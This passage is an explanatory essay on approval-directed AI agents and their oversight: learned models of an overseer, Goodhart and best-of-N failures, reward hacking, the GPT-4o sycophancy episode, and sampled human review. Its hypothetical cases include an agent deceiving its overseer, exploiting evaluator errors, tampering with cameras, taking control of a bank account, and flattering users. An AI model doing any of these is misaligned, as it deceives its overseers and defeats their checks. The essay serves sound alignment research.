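Byrnes explains that the agent needs a learned model of Hugh because Hugh could not evaluate all its plans himself. A human going about his day considers several plans a second, or many millions a year, and useful AI systems would have to do the equivalent of a great many person-years of work. Byrnes estimates that they would need billions or trillions of evaluations. Even one evaluation might be impossible for a human, because the plans would be in the terms of the AI's own model of the world, which people may not be able to read. The learned model would have to evaluate the plans instead, and it may disagree with the real Hugh.

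Demski's bridge example shows how a learned model can fit all its training data and still be wrong. Suppose the system has an accurate physical model of the world, so a video in front of the camera no longer fools it. People then label situations in that model as bridge-building or not. The system might learn "bridge-building", or it might learn "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building in this data set". The second always fits the labels at least as well as the first, because it also fits the labellers' mistakes. Negative examples can't rule it out, since nobody can label the same situation both ways.

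A model of Hugh could go wrong in the same way. If it learned to predict what leads to a high entry in the ratings file instead of what Hugh would approve of, it would score the plan to deceive Hugh highly. The fourth step would then fail before anyone had manipulated Hugh, because the model's scores would not reflect his objection. Smaller errors could matter too. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued that an agent that searches for plans its evaluator rates highly is also searching for the evaluator's mistakes.

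Demski sketches a remedy in which people give feedback on the system's hypotheses as well as on examples. For instance, they could classify cases of bridge-building in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything, which would separate the two ideas. He isn't sure exactly how this should work. It would also require the system to explain its learned models in terms people can understand, which he regards as a large, separate problem.

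Competing with planners is a problem for an approval-directed agent because it cannot choose an action purely for its consequences. A planner can make an odd-looking first move because it has worked out the next nine. An approval-directed agent makes that move only if it predicts that Hugh, the overseer, would rate it highly, so Hugh as the agent models him must understand the purpose of the move or trust the reasoning behind it.

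Byrnes restates this as a limit on what the agent can think about. If Hugh is outside the agent, the agent can use concepts he has never heard of to produce results he likes, but if a model of Hugh evaluates every plan, the agent is restricted by what Hugh would understand. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing advanced nanotechnology and considering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. The model of Hugh can't rate the idea because Hugh wouldn't know what it meant.

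A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human understands well enough to rerun the experiments. The commenter reasoned that a new concept is either nonsense, which the simulated human should reject, or built from other concepts that are hopefully easier to grasp. This would help only if the chain of explanation were short enough for someone with Hugh's abilities to follow. Christiano instead proposed strengthening the overseer through amplification.

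### Pride as a working case

Christiano planned to build approval-directed agents by iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which alternates between amplifying an overseer and training a new assistant to reproduce the amplified overseer's work. Byrnes has never believed that these methods would work very well, and he expects systems built with them to be too weak to matter much, either as a danger or as a defence against more powerful AI. One commenter doubted this, pointing out that the language model GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open problem in mathematics, but didn't say how closely that model's training resembles Christiano's procedure.

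Byrnes wants to keep the idea of an approval-directed agent without those methods. He works on the safety of brain-like AI, which learns and plans using algorithms similar to the brain's. He looks for the four steps in human psychology. In 2022 he argued that people already behave more or less like observation-utility agents. Many would refuse an electrode that gave them constant pleasure, because they judge the offer by what they want now. In 2026 he proposed that pride plays the role of the overseer's current judgement.

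His example is Alex, who is proud of being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. If the trick worked, the real Hugh would be impressed later. But while Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan feels bad to him now, even if he is sure he could get away with it.

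Byrnes attributes this feeling to Approval Reward, a hypothesised part of the brain's innate reward function. When Alex thinks of himself as honest, he feels pride and an immediate burst of pleasure. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes traces this drive to a brain circuit that he thinks underlies compassion, spite, and much of people's status-seeking and norm-following. He divides the circuit's effects into four streams of reward, called Sympathy, Approval, Schadenfreude and Provocation Reward. Unlike a rating that an overseer enters, Approval Reward arises inside Alex in response to his own thoughts, whether or not the real Hugh ever hears about them.

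If Byrnes is right, imagining a person's judgement while planning can steer a capable mind away from manipulating that person. He thinks the idea is more than plausible, because people are generally intelligent and some of them work this way. An AI might have a similar motive, with its supervisor in Hugh's place and virtues such as loyalty, obedience and forthrightness added to honesty.

Approval constrains the human less than it constrains Christiano's agent. Byrnes admits that Alex may trick Hugh anyway if other considerations outweigh his distaste. Arthur, by definition, takes the action with the highest expected rating, so it has no other motives that could outweigh Hugh's disapproval. Because Alex's pride is only one of his motives, his example shows that an imagined judge can influence planning but gives little evidence about what happens when the judge's opinion alone determines the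 action.

Byrnes presents Approval Reward as a hypothesis about the brain and offers no plan for building safe AI. He says he doesn't know whether the human analogy solves either of Demski's problems.

### When the imagined judge is wrong

A commenter questioned whether people can show that Demski's problems have a solution. They suggested that the most intelligent people may choose mathematics over philosophy or long-term strategy because others can check mathematical work more easily. If so, human judges also struggle to evaluate minds more capable than their own.

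Byrnes replied that his point was narrower. A string theorist might take pride in acting in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, and this might influence his conduct at work, even though neither could evaluate a string theory paper and so neither is supervising him. On this account, the imagined judge can disapprove of faking a result without understanding the physics. That helps with misconduct the physicist himself recognises, but not when someone would have to follow the physics to see that a claim was misleading.

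The commenter then raised a more basic objection, that no feedback loop corrects imagined approval if it comes to differ from what is actually good. Suppose Alex once heard Hugh praise a blunt remark and concluded that Hugh despises tact. If Hugh is alive and they still meet, he can tell Alex that he has misunderstood. If Hugh has died, or never existed, the imagined Hugh goes on approving of Alex's rudeness, and Alex feels proud of it. Alex doesn't use trickery to win Hugh's praise because he isn't guided by Hugh's actual reactions, but for the same reason his mistake can persist.

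Byrnes answered that his essay contained no plan, and that he wasn't interested in copying human motives directly into AI. He studies them to learn how motivation works, and compares this to the Wright brothers, who learned from soaring birds but built an aeroplane that didn't look like a bird. The commenter couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy who worked mainly for the imagined approval of historical or fictional characters. Byrnes replied that if even a few people sometimes act from such a motive, a brain can produce it, and he can try to find out how.

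He believes that some people do act from it, even when they are confident that nobody will ever find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. This also answers another commenter's suggestion that Alex's honesty might serve long-term cooperation, since Hugh would turn against him if he discovered the trick. Fear of discovery can't explain honesty in someone who is sure he won't be found out, although a habit formed under that fear might persist.

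Byrnes thinks this kind of pride develops from a lifetime of other people's approval. The imagined Hugh would then have some basis in real reactions, but later reactions wouldn't necessarily correct him. In the reply, Byrnes defends studying human pride but doesn't answer the objection for anyone who wants to build an AI on the same principle. A designer could keep retraining the stand-in on the real Hugh's ratings, but the corrections would be only as good as those ratings.

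The first commenter also doubted that an AI would inherit whatever makes proud people safe. People may do good partly because their intelligence is limited, and if a designer limited an AI's intelligence for safety, someone else would copy the design and remove the limit. Another participant thought the important constraints might be having a single body and growing up among others of similar ability, since even a person with terrible aims can do little without persuading other people to help. The discussion also included the possibility that an AI with something like Approval Reward would seek approval from copies of itself instead of from people, and that its values would drift with those of the copies.

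## The objection that maximising approval is still maximising

An approval-directed agent still maximises something, and one reader of Christiano's original essay asked whether avoiding that wasn't the whole point. Other critics share Turner's worry that searching for high ratings also means searching for the evaluator's mistakes. IssaRice collects several versions of this doubt in *Possibility of act-based agents*. One commenter quoted there accepts that an overseer might disapprove of maximising, and that the agent would then avoid it. But until somebody writes down the mathematics the agent would use instead, it may still be maximising a score, with the same problems.

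### The model's mistakes and Hugh's mistakes

Suppose Hugh has always liked letters that say "as agreed", because they remind clients of real agreements. Arthur's model has learned to associate the phrase with high ratings, so it predicts 0.97 for a letter that cites an agreement nobody made. Hugh would give it 0.05, and Arthur could discover the error by showing him the letter.

Suppose Arthur drafts a contract with a clause that will ruin the studio if a supplier goes bankrupt. Hugh wouldn't spot the danger even after a few hours of reflection, and would rate the contract 0.95. Arthur's model correctly predicts that rating. Showing Hugh the contract wouldn't expose the problem, because the error is in his own judgment.

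The description of an action can also mislead Hugh. A reader of Christiano's essay imagined a computer powerful enough to simulate Hugh atom by atom. The simulated Hugh reads a detailed description of each action Arthur could take and turns a dial to show his approval. This design has no learned model that could mispredict Hugh, but the reader expected the search to find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes the simulated Hugh into approving. One reply pointed out that the harm comes from reading the description, so carrying out the sequence needn't hurt anyone. Arthur would still be acting on a rating that had nothing to do with the merits of the action.

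These errors add up:

predicted approval = G(a) + H(a) + M(a)

G(a) is how good action a really is, H(a) is Hugh's error, and M(a) is the model's error. Hugh's approval on reflection, V(a), is G(a) + H(a). Better training can shrink M(a), but H(a) shrinks only if Hugh becomes a better judge.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if Arthur's model overrates every action by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so Arthur makes the same choice. The errors become a problem when the model overrates some actions more than others.

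Suppose Arthur has 1,000 actions to choose from. Their true approval V follows a standard normal distribution, so the average action scores 0 and about two thirds fall between −1 and 1. The model's error M is independent of V and has the same distribution. The predicted score V + M then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The winning action therefore has a predicted score of about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Because V and M have the same spread, each contributes half of a high score on average:

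E[V | V + M = 4.6] = 4.6 / 2 = 2.3

Arthur expects approval of 4.6 and gets 2.3. The model's error averages 0 across all actions but 2.3 for the action Arthur chooses, because he is more likely to choose an action whose approval the model overestimates. The same calculation applies if the model is perfect and Hugh makes the errors. The chosen action's V is then 4.6, and its real goodness G is 2.3.

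This result is less damaging to approval-direction than it might seem. An action worth 2.3 is better than almost 99% of the alternatives. If the errors are normally distributed, a wider search also keeps finding better actions, even though the gap between their predicted and actual value grows.

Rare but enormous errors are much worse. Suppose Arthur's model predicts Hugh's approval perfectly, except that it overrates one action in 10,000 by amounts ranging from hundreds to millions. If the search includes such an action, Arthur chooses it, whatever Hugh would think of it. Hugh's true approval of the chosen action is 0 on average, the same as for an action picked at random.

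| Actions searched | Best true approval available | Winner's predicted approval, normal errors | Winner's true approval, normal errors | Winner's true approval, rare enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The model with rare errors is the better one for a search of 1,000 actions but useless for a search of 100,000. A designer who checked it on a few hundred actions would probably find no errors.

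Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose an agent considers only actions with a predicted score above a threshold t. If the error is independent of V and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, then

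E[V | V + M ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

An extreme score eventually carries no information about what Hugh would think, because a huge error is so much more common than a hugely good action that it becomes the likelier explanation. If errors are independent and light-tailed, so that large ones are much rarer, and V has no upper limit, the winner's expected approval instead grows without bound.

Developers often restrain this kind of optimisation by penalising a trained system for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, because a system can earn an arbitrarily high score while barely departing from its original behaviour and being no more useful. Choosing the best of n samples avoids the most severe form of this problem for one class of heavy-tailed rewards, according to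 *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026).

### When the worst actions are the hardest to predict

An agent that falls back to the average is useless but not especially dangerous. The search favours harmful actions only if the errors are related to how bad the actions are.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied that case for systems that generate N candidates and return the one with the highest score. They found that even normally distributed errors can make the returned candidate worse than a random choice if the errors vary most among the worst candidates. For example, Arthur's model might predict Hugh's opinion of ordinary letters accurately, but its predictions for bizarre ones might be little better than chance. Most bizarre letters would get low or middling scores, but if there were enough of them, some would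 get the highest scores of all.

A related calculation appears in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026). Suppose correct answers have an average score of μ_c with standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have a lower average μ_w but a wider spread σ_w. Searching more candidates helps at first, because correct answers score higher on average. It starts to hurt when the search is large enough for the best-scoring wrong answer to catch up, at roughly

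n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If correct answers average 1 with a spread of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a spread of 1.3, n* is about 260. Reducing the spread of the wrong answers to 1.2 raises n* to about 270,000. A test with 1,000 candidates could therefore reveal the problem in the first case but miss it in the second. Gui and colleagues likewise warn that a curve still rising at the end of a test may turn down later.

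### Three critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's claim that even a rough model of people would predict that they don't approve of being killed. According to Christiano's comment on Arbital, Yudkowsky worried that a model might generalise from its examples that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, with a notion of utility that differs from theirs. This rule could fit Hugh's ratings of ordinary actions well. But an action that killed Hugh might have the highest expected utility under the model's notion, and the model would then predict that Hugh approves of it.

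Christiano replied that this would be an objectively bad prediction of Hugh, and that people find it comically bad. He thought the disagreement was about how hard it is for a machine to notice that such a prediction is wrong, or at least uncertain. It may look easy to us only because we are humans predicting humans, but he stood by his claim.

Ryan Carey, another commenter, accepted the part of Christiano's argument that says if an agent picks actions at random from a range that resembles what people do, actions near the good ones may well be good too. He doubted that this holds when an agent searches for the highest score. The search may find an unforeseen maximum, an action nobody had considered when deciding that the score was safe. It may also push some feature of the agent's actions to an extreme, which Carey calls edge instantiation.

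Carey's objection is harder to answer than Yudkowsky's because it doesn't require the model to be wrong about killing people in general. Suppose the model correctly predicts disapproval for all but one in a million disastrous plans. If Arthur's search covers ten million of them, the model will wrongly predict approval for about ten, and those will compete for the highest score. A model that reliably identifies a bad plan when given one can therefore still fail when the agent searches widely enough to find the exceptions.

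Alex Turner has defended both sides of this dispute at different times. In an early discussion, he found approval-based methods intriguing because the agent does what a predictor recommends at each step, which he distinguished from maximising a signal. He thought that only a very specific kind of policy reliably pursues intermediate goals, such as gaining power, and that maximisation tends to produce such policies but prediction errors almost certainly wouldn't. He expected a worse predictor to make the agent less useful, but not to make it work against people. Turner said he held these opinions lightly, since he had only started reading Christiano's work. Another participant objected that an approval-directed agent also has to learn what it means for Hugh to consider something at length. Turner answered that he was comparing how the methods fail, and that both could have the same difficulties.

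Later, Turner argued against building agents that aim at high evaluations of their plans, and he counted approval-directed agents among them. He compared an agent that wants diamonds with one that wants a diamond-grading program to output a high number. Both might use the same program to compare plans. But Turner expected the second agent to have learned tricks that work on the program, and to consider plans like studying its code. The first agent might occasionally overrate a plan by accident, but it wouldn't have succeeded by fooling the program in the past and wouldn't look for ways to do it.

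Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered that both agents choose plans according to the output of some model, so either could choose a plan the model overrates. If the grader can examine plans and gives a low score to any that would trick it, the second agent might also be fine. Shah thought Turner needed to show that graders are very bad at noticing such tricks. He also asked how a designer would produce an agent that simply wants the right thing, since training could just as easily produce one that wants something slightly different.

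Turner's two positions conflict less than they seem to. His early point was that a poor predictor needn't give Arthur any long-term aim if Arthur consults it step by step. His later argument is about the search within a single step, where an agent that wants high scores has an incentive to find the predictor's weaknesses. Christiano had suggested removing that incentive by making the agent's internal reasoning approval-directed as well.

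### One action at a time

According to IssaRice's summary, Christiano answers the brainwashing example by saying that the agent searches over single actions, not whole sequences. A harmful sequence can therefore happen only if each step would receive high approval.

Suppose Arthur could take sole control of the studio's bank account in three steps: become a signatory, redirect the bank's alerts to its own inbox, and remove Hugh from the account. If Arthur rated whole sequences, it would only need to find one clever description that made the full plan look good. It can't do that if it rates each step on its own. It never takes the third step if Hugh would give that step 0.02, and it has no reason to take the first two as preparation.

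Hugh could still approve of every step and dislike the result. He might hand over ten small tasks, each for a good reason, and then find that he no longer understands his own accounts. Arthur wouldn't have planned that, but rating each step separately would have prevented it only if Hugh had thought about where the steps were leading.

The protection also depends on what counts as one action. IssaRice notes that Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single action. Even writing one email is a large action, because 20 yes-or-no choices about the wording give Arthur 2²⁰, or about a million, emails to choose from. Some could be far more persuasive than their contents justify. Arthur could instead ask for approval of each choice of words, but Hugh would have trouble rating half a sentence.

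### Sampling from good actions

Carey mentions quantilising as the alternative to optimising. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the things a person might plausibly do. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than always taking the best one. This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

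The approval figures below assume the normal errors from the earlier example. The chance of choosing a wildly overrated action assumes that one in 10,000 actions is this overrated.

| How Arthur chooses | Predicted approval | True approval | Chance of choosing a wildly overrated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| At random from the top 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1% |
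| Best of 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10% |

Choosing from the top 1% keeps about four fifths of the benefit of maximising and cuts the risk of choosing an overrated action by a factor of ten. If the search covered 100,000 actions, the maximiser would almost certainly choose one, while the quantiliser's risk would stay at 1%.

A quantiliser's safety depends on its base distribution. If plausible human actions rarely cause disasters, its actions rarely will, but if the base distribution includes strange actions that nobody has tried, the limit on its risk offers much less protection. Small risks also accumulate, so at 0.1% per decision, Arthur has a 63% chance of choosing at least one wildly overrated action in 1,000 decisions. Making q smaller to get better results moves the agent back towards maximising. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about actions above a threshold covers an agent that picks at random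 from those actions, so a quantiliser with a small enough q is subject to the same heavy-tailed errors.

### Learned ratings under optimisation

Reward models, which developers train to predict which responses people prefer, are the closest existing counterpart to Arthur's predictor. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a system is optimised to score highly on one. They used a large fixed reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its judgements. As the system moved further from its original behaviour, its score from the fixed model first rose and then fell, while its score from the model it was optimised against kept rising.

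Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this set-up with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and up to 300,000 comparisons between responses. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of rating data can support. If K is the permitted KL divergence and M now stands for the number of comparisons, the improvement is roughly proportional to

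√min(K, log M)

Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks making the system worse. More comparisons raise this limit very slowly. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

Developers can also collect new ratings as the system changes and retrain the reward model on them. This slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey reports a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

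These experiments don't show that current reward models have heavy-tailed errors, as in the worst case. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. They suggest that Gao's results arose because the errors were not independent of the responses' usefulness. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 candidate responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring responses were still better than average. The six failures all occurred in a programming task, where choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs with the reward model Starling-7B lowered the rate of correct programs by about 16 percentage points compared with choosing at random.

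So optimising against a learned rating usually helps at the scales that Gui and colleagues tested, though it occasionally fails badly. An agent like Arthur might search far more than 32 options, and these tests can't rule out that results would get worse at that scale.

### When people approve of the wrong thing

The reward-model experiments mainly measure M, the model's error, because they compare the model's scores with another model's or with answers that a computer can check. Hugh's errors are visible in sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when criticism would be more useful. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback could make a model better at convincing people that its answers were correct without making the answers more accurate.

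On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but users in a trial rated it well and OpenAI released it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

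A thumbs-up is approval reported in the moment. Many of those users might have disapproved of the same replies after a few hours of thought, so the episode doesn't show that V(a) itself rewards flattery. It shows that training on quick ratings in place of V(a) can produce flattery, even when other rewards discourage it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people rate assistants that differ in how readily they agree. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be agreeable, one more strongly than the other, and the fourth received no special instructions. They measured how often each version answered correctly while a simulated user pressed it to change its answer. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of the versions.

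| Version | Correct answers under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% |

Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. If a developer used those ratings to choose among the four, the accurate version would be at a disadvantage. But the agreeable versions didn't get significantly higher ratings than the one without special instructions, so choosing by ratings wouldn't clearly favour extreme flattery. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly either.

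Training on human preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After training on example conversations, the models were already about as sycophantic as the finished versions. The next stage, training on people's preferences, raised the sycophancy score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one of the other cases, the rate at which a model abandoned correct answers under pressure fell from 53.4% to 48.0%.

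This is good evidence against blaming all sycophancy on approval. It is weaker evidence about an agent like Arthur, because these models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected responses and didn't search for whatever a rater would score highest. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found no substantial trend towards more flattery or agreement, though developers have been working to reduce sycophancy, and that may partly explain the result.

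## Why an idealised score is hard to train on

The reward models in those experiments all learned from ratings that a person or another model had given. Arthur, the agent in Christiano's design, maximises V(a), the judgement Hugh would reach after thinking action a over. Nobody observes that judgement, so a designer has no examples of actions paired with their V scores to train Arthur on. She must either define V in some other way or train Arthur on a score that people can supply and hope it is close to V.

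### Three ways to specify approval

Christiano separated this problem from the problem of building intelligence in *Approval directed agents* by supposing that a black box did all the hard thinking. A programmer then only had to connect the box to Hugh's approval, and her method would depend on what kind of question the box could answer.

The most convenient box gives a probability for any sentence in ordinary language, so the programmer can ask it how Hugh would rate each action after a few hours' thought. If she wants a better overseer, she rewrites the question, perhaps replacing "Hugh" with "Hugh and three good accountants". This is easy because the box already has all her concepts, including "Hugh" and "good".

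At the other extreme, the box can judge only exact mathematical statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". The programmer would have to write out Hugh, his desk and his few hours of thought as an algorithm. Christiano (2012) had already attempted something similar in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He gave what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution. Two years later he was still hesitant about such definitions, but he found it encouraging that anyone could make progress on so extreme a case.

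One obstacle is separating Hugh from the rest of the world. Formal approaches often rely on the shortest program that produces a given output, so they might define Hugh as the shortest program that reproduces his recorded behaviour. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) points out that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest program will essentially be that description. It would reproduce every email Hugh ever wrote, but it would not isolate Hugh, so the programmer could not give him two more hours.

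Christiano's third box is a function learner, which sees examples of the form f(x) = y and predicts the value for a new x. Here the programmer has to define Hugh's approval through the examples themselves. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of two series. `observation[T]` is what its sensors record at time T, and `approval[T](a)` is the score of action a at time T, which stays blank unless Hugh fills it in. The process then repeats four steps:

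1. Arthur predicts `approval[T](a)` for each available action and takes the action with the highest expected value.
2. The clock moves on by one step, and Arthur records the next observation.
3. If he likes, Hugh enters a value of `approval[t](a′)` for any time t and any action a′.
4. Arthur updates its model and returns to step 1.

Suppose a client asks for a discount at time 812. Arthur predicts that Hugh would rate granting 5% at 0.7 and asking him first at 0.6, so it grants the discount. At time 813 it records the client's thanks. On Friday Hugh reads the week's letters and enters 0.2 for granting the discount at time 812 and 0.9 for asking him, although Arthur never asked. When the next client wants a discount, Arthur predicts a higher rating for asking Hugh, so it asks him.

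Hugh never fills in most entries, so Arthur predicts what he would enter if he entered anything. This can distort the prediction, because the actions Hugh chooses to rate may not be typical. Suppose Hugh would give 90 out of 100 letters a rating of 0.9 and the other ten a rating of 0.1, an average of 0.82, and Arthur can't tell in advance which letters will be bad. Hugh rates all ten bad letters, because they annoy him, but only ten of the good ones, so the ratings he enters average 0.5. If "ask Hugh first" has a predicted rating of 0.6, Arthur will ask about every letter, even though Hugh would have preferred it to write them without asking.

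Christiano suggested giving Arthur other facts about approval as well as sample values, which would allow approaches between learning from examples and working from an explicit definition.

### Which Hugh, after how much thought

A designer who trains on examples still has to decide what they are examples of. The ratings in Arthur's records come from a web form, so `approval` could mean the opinion of a man called Hugh or whatever someone enters while logged in to Hugh's account. Both hypotheses fit the records equally well, and their predictions differ only when someone else uses the account, such as when Hugh's nephew borrows his laptop. According to *Abstract approval-direction*, defining "the user" seems to amount to understanding how learning works, above all how a system learns concepts or a language without labelled examples. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute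 had been studying related problems, such as how an agent should find its operator within its own model of the world.

"Upon reflection" is just as unclear. *On the limits of idealized values* discusses the philosophical view that what is valuable for a person depends on the attitudes he would have after some idealisation. It lists several things idealisation might mean: having all the relevant information, vividly imagining the relevant facts, losing his biases, or reaching the end of a long process of argument or of negotiation among representatives of different perspectives. These can lead to different judgments. Hugh might approve of dropping a struggling supplier if he knew everything about its finances, but not if he vividly imagined the last day at its workshop.

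The designer can't simply infer reflective judgements from Hugh's behaviour, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of wishes and mistakes. When Hugh gave a rating of 0.3 to the reminder that included the order number, he may have wanted the client to pay and misread the message on his phone. Or he may have read it correctly and disliked order numbers. To know what he would say without his mistakes, the designer must already know which of his ratings were mistakes.

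Christiano preferred to define an explicit procedure for reflecting. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagined a person who receives a question and has a few days to answer it. The person can write programs, run experiments and talk to friends, and can also put any other question to an oracle J, which answers immediately. Write R(J) for the function that gives the person's final answers when this oracle is available. J represents the person's considered judgement if

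J = R(J)

so that several more days of thought, with J at hand, would leave all of J's answers as they were. A mathematical result called Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may answer at random.

This kind of reflection is powerful. Someone who wants to know whether White wins a chess position can ask J about each position White could reach in one move, and J's answers come from the same procedure, repeated until checkmate. But even a precisely defined procedure can produce bad judgments. A four-year-old who followed this one would still have poor opinions about political economy. Christiano hoped that adults differ because they know to ask how they should approach a question. The equation may also have bad solutions, such as a J that answers every question with a text so persuasive that anyone who reads it gives the same text as their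 answer. He was optimistic that people could catch such failures by examining their own reasoning in enough detail.

### A million quick ratings

Suppose the designer leaves reflection undefined, trains Arthur's predictor on the ratings Hugh types after a minute, and hopes it will learn what he would conclude after a week. For simplicity, suppose also that every rating is either "good" or "bad", and that Hugh's one-minute and one-week ratings agree on 95% of actions. In the other 5%, his quick rating is wrong, always because he takes any unfamiliar reference number for a typing error.

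| Quick ratings in the training data | Ratings that contradict "what Hugh types after a minute" | Ratings that contradict "what Hugh would conclude after a week" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

More data does not correct a systematic error in Hugh's ratings. If his errors were random slips, about 95 of 100 ratings of similar letters would be right, and the predictor could learn the usual answer. But when he misreads every letter that has an unfamiliar reference number, all 100 ratings of such letters are wrong, and a million more would train the predictor to reproduce his misreading more exactly.

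Christiano gives a simpler case in Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*. If people train a system to reproduce their labels for which scenes contain humans, he expects more sophisticated systems to converge on the labels. He advises against assuming that a system will instead learn which scenes really contain humans and correct the labellers when they err. He especially advises against this kind of assumption for messier concepts such as "what Hugh wants".

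Some slow ratings would help. Suppose Hugh's considered judgement differs from his quick one on 5% of actions. If he spent a week on each of 59 actions, there would be a 95% chance of finding at least one such case, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05, and the designer could expect about three. If she added these to a million quick ratings without marking them, they would barely affect the predictor's output. She would have to record how long Hugh thought about each rating and ask the predictor what he would say after a week. The predictor would then have to extrapolate from about three corrections.

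Even with a week to think, Hugh can't correct an error if he lacks the evidence. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that predicts what cameras will show and searches for actions whose predicted images look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. A person judging the images may then approve of a catastrophe, even though the prediction model contains the facts that would have changed his mind.

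### Real scores for a small share of actions

Christiano preferred to train on real ratings. That settles both definitions, because the user is whoever does the rating and reflection is whatever that person does beforehand. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that this is a huge change with its own problems.

*Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a scheme with two learners. The system carries out most of what learner A proposes, and a human operator gives a score from −1 to 1 to the few proposals that learner B challenges. Only those scores train A, so A in effect acts as if the operator will review every proposal.

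B's scores determine when it speaks up. It earns 0 for letting a proposal pass and gains or loses a point for a challenge, so if r is the probability that the operator will find the challenge appropriate, B expects

r × 1 + (1 − r) × (−1) = 2r − 1

from challenging, so it challenges only when r is above one half. This doesn't mean B must ignore a proposal with a 10% chance of ruining the studio. The operator decides what counts as appropriate, and she can reward B for raising a serious doubt that turns out to be unfounded.

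Both learners also need a description of the situation they are in. Christiano calls this a subtle part of the proposal, because ordinary training would change any internal record of the situation in ways that might ruin its format. He suggests having A manage the record through its own actions, such as forgetting part of the history or writing down a useful note, which the operator could score like any other action.

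Scores of this kind are scarce. Christiano noted in 2014 that there is far more data on what causes what than on what a user approves of. He regarded this as an ordinary problem for AI research and gave an example from his own programming, a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. The model could also have requested more labels when it was unsure.

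An agent that handles a whole business is a harder case. Suppose Arthur takes a million actions a day and an operator reviews one in 1,000 at random. If one action in 100,000 has a particular fault, Arthur makes ten such mistakes a day, and the operator sees one about every 100 days, by which time Arthur has made about 1,000. There is a 37% chance that she will have seen none after 100 days.

B can shorten the operator's wait to see a faulty proposal if it recognises the fault. Christiano's scheme sends one proposal in a hundred to B, or 10,000 a day. If B challenges a tenth of them, the operator still does 1,000 reviews a day. About every ten days, B receives a faulty proposal, and if it always challenges the fault, the operator sees one that often instead of every 100 days. But B learns which challenges are appropriate from her scores, and she can't have scored a fault she has never seen.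 If B consistently lets that fault pass, it never reaches her.

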